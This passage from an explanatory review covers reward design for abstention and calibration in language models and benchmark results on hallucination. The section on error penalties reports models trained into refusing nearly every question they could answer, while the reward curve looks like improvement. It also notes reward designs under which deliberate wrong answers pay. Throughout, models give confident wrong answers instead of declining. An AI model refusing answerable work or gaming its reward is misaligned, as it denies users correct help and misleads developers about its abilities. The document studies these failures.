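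Both of those models, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and one called s1, learned to reason by supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. The drop is therefore evidence about training on reasoning, and only indirectly about rewards. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the effect of rewards more directly by comparing successive versions of Tülu 3, an openly published model. They found that the last stage of training, reinforcement learning on answers a program can check, reduced abstention. An automatic judge that agreed with people 88% of the time decided what counted as abstaining, so small differences between stages deserve little weight.

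*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal signs of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain accordingly. Ordinary chat models similarly have internal signals of doubt that are only loosely connected to their answers. More recent small models still have the problem. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven reasoning models and found that they generally did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, while writing at least as much reasoning. It attributes this to the reasoning training, based on a comparison with instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

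### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues had the model do two things after its reasoning: give an answer, and state a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR, adds a Brier score to the usual reward:

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong

If an answer is right with probability p and the model gives it confidence q, the average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². The slope in q is 2(p − q), so the reward is highest when the stated confidence equals p. The average reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 30% chance of being right earns an average of 0.09 at a stated confidence of 30%, and −0.40 at 100%.

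The correctness term is necessary because, with the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Even with the correctness term, some scoring rules fail. If log loss replaced the Brier score, a model that stated its true chance p of being correct would earn an average reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). That is 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong but −0.19 for an answer with a 50% chance of being correct. An answer with less than about a 65% chance would earn less on average than a deliberate mistake. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty can't exceed 1.

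They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with questions from HotpotQA that require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create real uncertainty, they removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The last two columns are averages over six other sets of questions:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
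|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, plus a separate model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the model's calibration error was almost exactly its share of wrong answers, 37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere. Its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Both results are what we would expect from a model that assigns about 100% confidence to every answer. RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error on the kind of question used in its training, but lowered accuracy by one point.

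An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is an improvement but still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that can't all be right. A version trained on mathematics had an error of 0.25 on other subjects, compared with 0.49 for ordinary training.

Most of RLCR's improvement comes from the reward rather than the prompt, which asks the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. When Damani and colleagues gave the ordinarily trained model the same prompt, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they left the analysis out of RLCR, the error was 0.09.

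### Rewarding abstention

The other approach puts the penalty directly into the reward. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, give +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. They compare this with an ordinary reward that gives −1 for both wrong answers and "I don't know".

Their training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and turns each reward into an advantage: the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. The following advantages are calculated for two groups of four answers:

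| Group | Reward | Right answer | "I don't know" | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 wrong, 1 "I don't know" | Right or wrong | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 wrong, 1 "I don't know" | TruthRL | – | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 right, 1 wrong, 1 "I don't know" | Right or wrong | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 right, 1 wrong, 1 "I don't know" | TruthRL | 0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

With the ordinary reward, the model learns nothing from questions it can't answer and learns not to abstain on questions it can. TruthRL's reward makes abstaining more likely when the group of sampled answers has more wrong answers than right ones, and less likely when it has more right ones. The model's own samples show which questions it gets wrong, so training doesn't require a list of facts the model lacks.

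The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. The share declined is calculated from the other two columns:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the instruction-tuned model | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
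| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Per hundred questions, TruthRL gave about four fewer right answers and twenty fewer wrong ones than the right-or-wrong reward did. On the hardest questions, which almost no method got right, it declined to answer 84.5%, while some other methods answered nearly all wrongly. TruthRL also carried over well to school mathematics, where it declined only 2.7% of the problems and got 84.6% right, while the researchers' version of R-Tuning declined 91%.

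Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining. With a reward of a for "I don't know", answering pays when p is above (1 + a)/2:

| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best. But their main measure, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, is the average of the reward used to train that model. If an abstention also counted half a point in the evaluation, the model trained with 0.5 would score 51.6, against 49.2 for the model trained with 0. The best reward depends on how harmful errors are in the intended use. The table does show that a trained penalty moves the model in the right direction, unlike a penalty announced in a prompt.

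A bare "I don't know" leaves the user with little to go on. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, therefore reward a model for also explaining what is missing. If a question has no answer, "I don't know" earns 0.3, and a correct explanation adds 0.7. If it has an answer, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on 4,600 worked examples, then trained it with this reward on a mix with about 30% unanswerable problems:

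| Model | Answerable, right | Answerable, declined | Unanswerable, declined | Unanswerable, declined with the right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Same, no penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Same, no unanswerable problems in training | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
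| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

A 3-billion-parameter model explained what was missing from unanswerable problems more often than DeepSeek-R1, which is hundreds of times larger. Liang and colleagues report no loss on answerable questions, which is true relative to the original model, but the model scored ten points lower on those questions than a version trained without unanswerable problems.

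Abstain-R1's reward also teaches a narrower skill than TruthRL's. It trains the model to abstain when the question is missing information, but not when the model doesn't know the answer. On an answerable question, abstaining loses a point and a wrong answer carries no penalty. A model that recognises a question about someone's birthday as answerable, but doesn't know the date, therefore scores higher by guessing.

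### When error penalties teach a model to refuse everything

Penalizing errors in training can also teach a model to decline nearly every question, including those it would almost always get right. Che, Yuan and colleagues showed this in August 2026 in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*.

Take a model that first decides whether to answer. It answers with probability a = 1/(1 + e^−v), where v is a score that training can adjust. Let m be the average reward for answering, p − (1 − p)k. Training changes v in proportion to

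a(1 − a) · [m − β(v − v₀)]

where v₀ is the score before training. If every question had its own v, training would settle where the bracket is zero, at v = v₀ + m/β. This is the regularised solution again, written for two options. With a small β, the model would answer when m is positive and abstain when it is negative, just as the confidence target intends.

A real model uses the same weights for all questions, so training on one question changes how it handles the others. Suppose it gets half the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4.5, which sets the target at 82%. On average, answering earns 0.45 points on an easy question and loses 3.4 on a hard one. The best policy would answer only the easy half, for an average of 0.23 points per question. But at the start, the model answers 88% of the questions in each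 half and loses about 1.3 points per question. The quickest way to lose less is to answer less overall, because the hard questions push the model away from answering far more strongly than the easy ones push it toward answering.

The KL term should stop the model from declining every question, but here it fails for two reasons. First, the penalty for declining everything is small. For a model that used to answer 88% of the time, the KL divergence is −ln 0.12, or 2.1, so with β = 0.01 the penalty is only 0.02 points. Second, the pull back towards v₀ is multiplied by a(1 − a), which falls from about 0.11 at the start to 0.0001 once the model answers only one question in 10,000. The reward from the easy questions is multiplied by the same factor, so both forces that could make the model answer again weaken together. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −1.3 towards 0, which looks like steady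 improvement to a developer who watches only that curve.

GRPO also distorts the penalty for wrong answers. When answers have become rare, a group contains at most one. If a group of 16 contains a single wrong answer, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty, so that answer's advantage is −√15, or about −3.9, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The model then trains as if the penalty were 1 and the target 50%, whatever values the developers chose.

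Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions. The model's first token had to be either a sign that it would answer or a refusal. On 500 questions that it could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so training had suppressed its answers without erasing the facts. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 100%. The same happened in all three repetitions. A 7-billion-parameter model, which they trained only once, also collapsed within ten steps, kept refusing for about 6,000 steps and then recovered on many of the questions.

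Their repair takes abstention out of training. The model always answers and always reports a confidence c, and the reward is

α · (1 if right, 0 if wrong) + 1 − (c − (1 if right, 0 if wrong))²

The operator then chooses a target t and hides every answer with a confidence below t. The model doesn't decide whether to answer, so training can't teach it to stop answering. The operator can change the target without retraining the model.

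Apart from the constant 1, this is RLCR's reward with an adjustable weight α on correctness. When the model's stated confidence equals its chance p of being right, a small increase in p changes the average reward at a rate of α − 1 + 2p. With α = 0, this rate is negative for every question the model gets right less than half the time, so getting those questions wrong more often would raise its reward. With RLCR's α = 1, improving on questions the model almost never gets right adds very little reward. Che and colleagues therefore recommend an α above 1 and used 2. In the small model, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions above the cut-off rose from 47% to about 80%. Its Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22, not much better than the 0.25 a model would get by always stating 50% confidence. The larger model's Brier score reached 0.05.

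They read the confidence from the model's internal activity with a simple probe, so their results don't show that a confidence figure the model writes out would work as well, though RLCR is some evidence that it can. The collapse has appeared only under conditions chosen to produce it, with a forced first token and a mix of questions on which answering loses points. The second condition may be common, though. Che and colleagues count at least 33 public frontier models that meet it on the factual benchmark AA-Omniscience, even with a penalty of only 1.

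TruthRL did not collapse, and Che and colleagues offer two reasons. Its penalty of 1 is the only value that GRPO doesn't distort, and retrieved documents probably meant that answering gained points on average. The second reason doesn't fit all of TruthRL's results. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B got 31% of the CRAG questions right and 48% wrong before training, so its answers were losing points on average. After training it got 25% right and 9% wrong, so it declined many more questions but still gave most of its right answers. A model can therefore start out losing points by answering and still not collapse. Nobody has yet tested how large the penalty can get before a model that phrases refusals in its own words stops answering.

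## How often current models answer wrongly instead of declining

Developers of the leading chat models rarely publish the rewards they train with, so outsiders can only test the finished models. A useful test has to measure separately how often a model answers correctly and, when it doesn't, how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining.

### Knowledge and guessing in AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built a benchmark that reports wrong answers and declined questions separately (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software. Each question has one short answer, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. GPT-5 generated the questions from published sources, and the researchers tested them on models from many companies to make sure they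 were hard enough.

The models answer from memory, without web search. The prompt tells them to admit it if they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. Another model then grades each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. A reply that admits ignorance and then suggests two possible names counts as not attempted, so the benchmark doesn't punish openly doubtful guesses. It reports three figures:

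accuracy = right / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, so multiplying it by (1 − accuracy) gives the share of all questions answered wrongly.

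OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how much this matters. In April 2026 it had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. It was therefore wrong on 0.86 × 43%, or about 37%, of all questions. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* (2026) gives its net score as 20, which confirms the calculation, since 57 − 37 = 20. The table compares it with two rivals from the same time and two models from the benchmark's launch in November 2025. It fills in unpublished figures from the formulas, and the last column leaves out partly right answers:

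| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score | Right, share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 | 42% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 33 | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 | 61% |

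GPT-5.5 gives 0.65 confident wrong answers for every right one (37 to 57), which is worse than Claude Opus 4.7's 0.43 and Gemini's 0.40. The website Live in the Future reported a ratio of 1.51 for GPT-5.5 because it divided 86, rather than 37, by 57.

A model can have a low hallucination rate and still give unreliable answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate at launch, but it declined most questions and was wrong on more than half of those it answered. Its answers were about as likely to be right as those of GPT-5, whose hallucination rate was three times as high. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have had a net score of 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested.

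### The latest results

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it for that reason alone, so its scores can't be compared with those in the table above. On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* had a different leader on each measure. Gemini 4 Carbon was first on net score with 54, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon, a separate Google model, had the lowest hallucination rate at 4%. The formulas again give most of the other figures:

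| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | At most 48% | 2–4% | At least 50% | 4% | At most 46 |

Argon's net score was below the top three, the lowest of which was 46. With its hallucination rate of 4%, an accuracy above about 48% would have put it in the top three. Its accuracy was therefore no higher than about 48%, and it left at least half of the questions without a full answer.

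Carbon's result is more impressive because it combined a low hallucination rate with high accuracy. About 93% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 76% for Fable. But Fable answered more questions correctly, and it would rank first if the scoring deducted less than about half a point for each wrong answer. Someone who checks every answer anyway may prefer Fable, but Carbon is the better choice for someone who can't check them.

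Accuracy also depends on how often a model declines to answer, since declining loses some questions it would have got right and guessing gets some right by luck. Carbon's knowledge may therefore nearly match Fable's, or exceed it. To find out, a tester would have to make both models answer every question, as Zong and colleagues did in their experiments with prompts.

Developers could train on the tenth of the questions that Artificial Analysis publishes, but there is no general sign of this. Across 86 models, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. Jackson and colleagues also caution that all the questions are in English, that many of their sources come from English-speaking countries, and that using GPT-5 to write them may favour related models.

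### Long answers with sources

One-line answers show whether a model guesses, but many people ask chatbots for explanations. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) tested such explanations with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The tested models had to cite a source for their factual claims, except in programming.

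A judge model with web search then took up to five claims from each reply and looked up the sources, reading the full text where it could. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist, if the model had misidentified it, or if it didn't support the claim. For programming, a whole reply counted if it contained a single invented package or function. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated claims, or of hallucinated replies for programming:

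| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

HalluHard is much stricter than a test of truth because it counts a true statement with the wrong source as a hallucination, so the 60% figure for Claude isn't the share of its claims that were false. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims about research papers, it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both models in the table, so the results are better evidence of the effect of search than of current error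 rates.

Outside programming, hallucinations became more common in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first reply reappeared later, so models were partly building on their own mistakes, as in the snowballing experiments. Follow-up questions may also require finer detail, which would raise the rate even if models didn't repeat earlier errors. In programming the rate fell, probably because the conversations moved from building a whole program to fixing one function.

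Fan and colleagues also asked short questions about obscure artworks and research papers, some real and some invented. Models usually declined when the work didn't exist and guessed more often when it was real but little known. The researchers suggest that the training text mentions a little-known work enough to prompt an answer but not enough for the model to get it right. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised Andrej Karpathy's name but couldn't recall his papers.

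### What web search repairs

Search works best when a question has a short answer that some page states. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and search on SimpleQA, which is close to the limit because about 3% of the benchmark's reference answers may be wrong. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives results for three models with and without search. Without search, Gemini 3 Pro answered 76% of questions correctly, GPT-5 56% and Claude Opus 4.5 31%. With search, they answered 84%, 78% and 73% correctly. The two tests used different questions, so the gains are not exact, but search seems to make up for much of what a model hasn't stored.

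In longer answers, search mainly stops models from inventing sources. HalluHard's results for research questions make it possible to separate invented or misidentified sources from real ones that don't support the claim:

| Model | Source invented or misidentified | Source real but doesn't support the claim | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28% | 47% | 25% |
| Same, with web search | 6% | 46% | 47% |
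| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 45% | 16% |
| Same, with web search | 7% | 23% | 70% |

With search, GPT-5.2 cited far fewer nonexistent sources, but the share of its claims that went beyond the contents of a real source hardly changed. Claude's share fell by half with search. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* concludes that search mostly reduces reference errors, which describes GPT-5.2's results much better than Claude's.

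Fan and colleagues offer two explanations for the claims that remain unsupported. Many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model may then have a paper's title and fill in the details itself. Claude also cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, so part of Claude's advantage may come from citing sources that are easier to read.

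With search, GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions and Claude's on programming rose slightly, by amounts that could be chance. More reasoning didn't reliably lower the rates either. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's rate was 46% without reasoning, 29% at low effort, 34% at medium and 26% at high. Claude's stayed at about 45% at every effort level. At higher effort, replies also contained more claims and sources, which gave the models more chances to make a mistake.

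### Developers' own figures

Developers report much lower error rates on ordinary conversations. According to AIgazine, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 reports that, for the version with reasoning, 0.8% of claims were incorrect and 5.8% of replies had at least one major error. OpenAI used prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations and had another model check the replies. These self-reported figures are consistent with HalluHard's 54%, because most everyday questions concern well-known facts and OpenAI didn't count a true claim with a bad citation as an error.

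According to the same card, major errors appeared in 7.3% of replies from GPT-5 and 8.8% from GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2's rate was therefore a third lower than GPT-5.1's but only a fifth lower than GPT-5's.

Claude Mythos Preview had an accuracy of 70.8% on AA-Omniscience, according to Anthropic's figures, which the online digest *Honesty & Hallucinations* reproduces. This figure doesn't distinguish wrong answers from declined questions in the other 29%. Anthropic also tested the model in 12 languages on facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. It answered 12.1% of these questions wrongly, the lowest share among the models compared.

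### Asking the same questions every day

The right answer to a question about current rules can change after a model is trained, a problem that AA-Omniscience barely covers. In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a project that put 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's staff graded the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about uncertainty and sources, timeliness, consistency and balance.

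Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions, such as those on asylum support. But some chatbots presented outdated figures as current, or described a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Grading answers by hand and repeating the questions daily are good ways to find such errors. However, twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots are wrong in general, and questions about British public life may not represent other subjects.

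Outdated answers are also harder to detect than invented birthdays. A model that has learned last year's figure well may give it every time, so repeated sampling would show no disagreement and there would be little internal sign of uncertainty. The model needs to look up the current figure, or at least recognise that this kind of figure changes.

### Why the scores don't identify a cause

None of these tests can show which training step makes one closed model guess more than another. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate of 86% could result from rewarding right answers without penalizing wrong ones, fine-tuning on facts that the base model hadn't stored, or training on too few examples of declining. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, training data or methods, so outsiders can't choose between these explanations.

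Size alone does not explain the differences. Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with publicly available weights, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. In HalluHard, however, larger versions of GPT-5 had lower hallucination rates, averaging 85% for the smallest, 76% for the middle one and 72% for the largest. HalluHard doesn't separate knowledge from guessing, so the larger versions may have done better simply because they knew more.

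To isolate the effect of a training step, researchers need to compare versions of the same model from before and after it, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with Tülu 3. Companies don't normally release these intermediate versions of their commercial models, but they could test them on AA-Omniscience's public questions and publish the hallucination rate after each stage.
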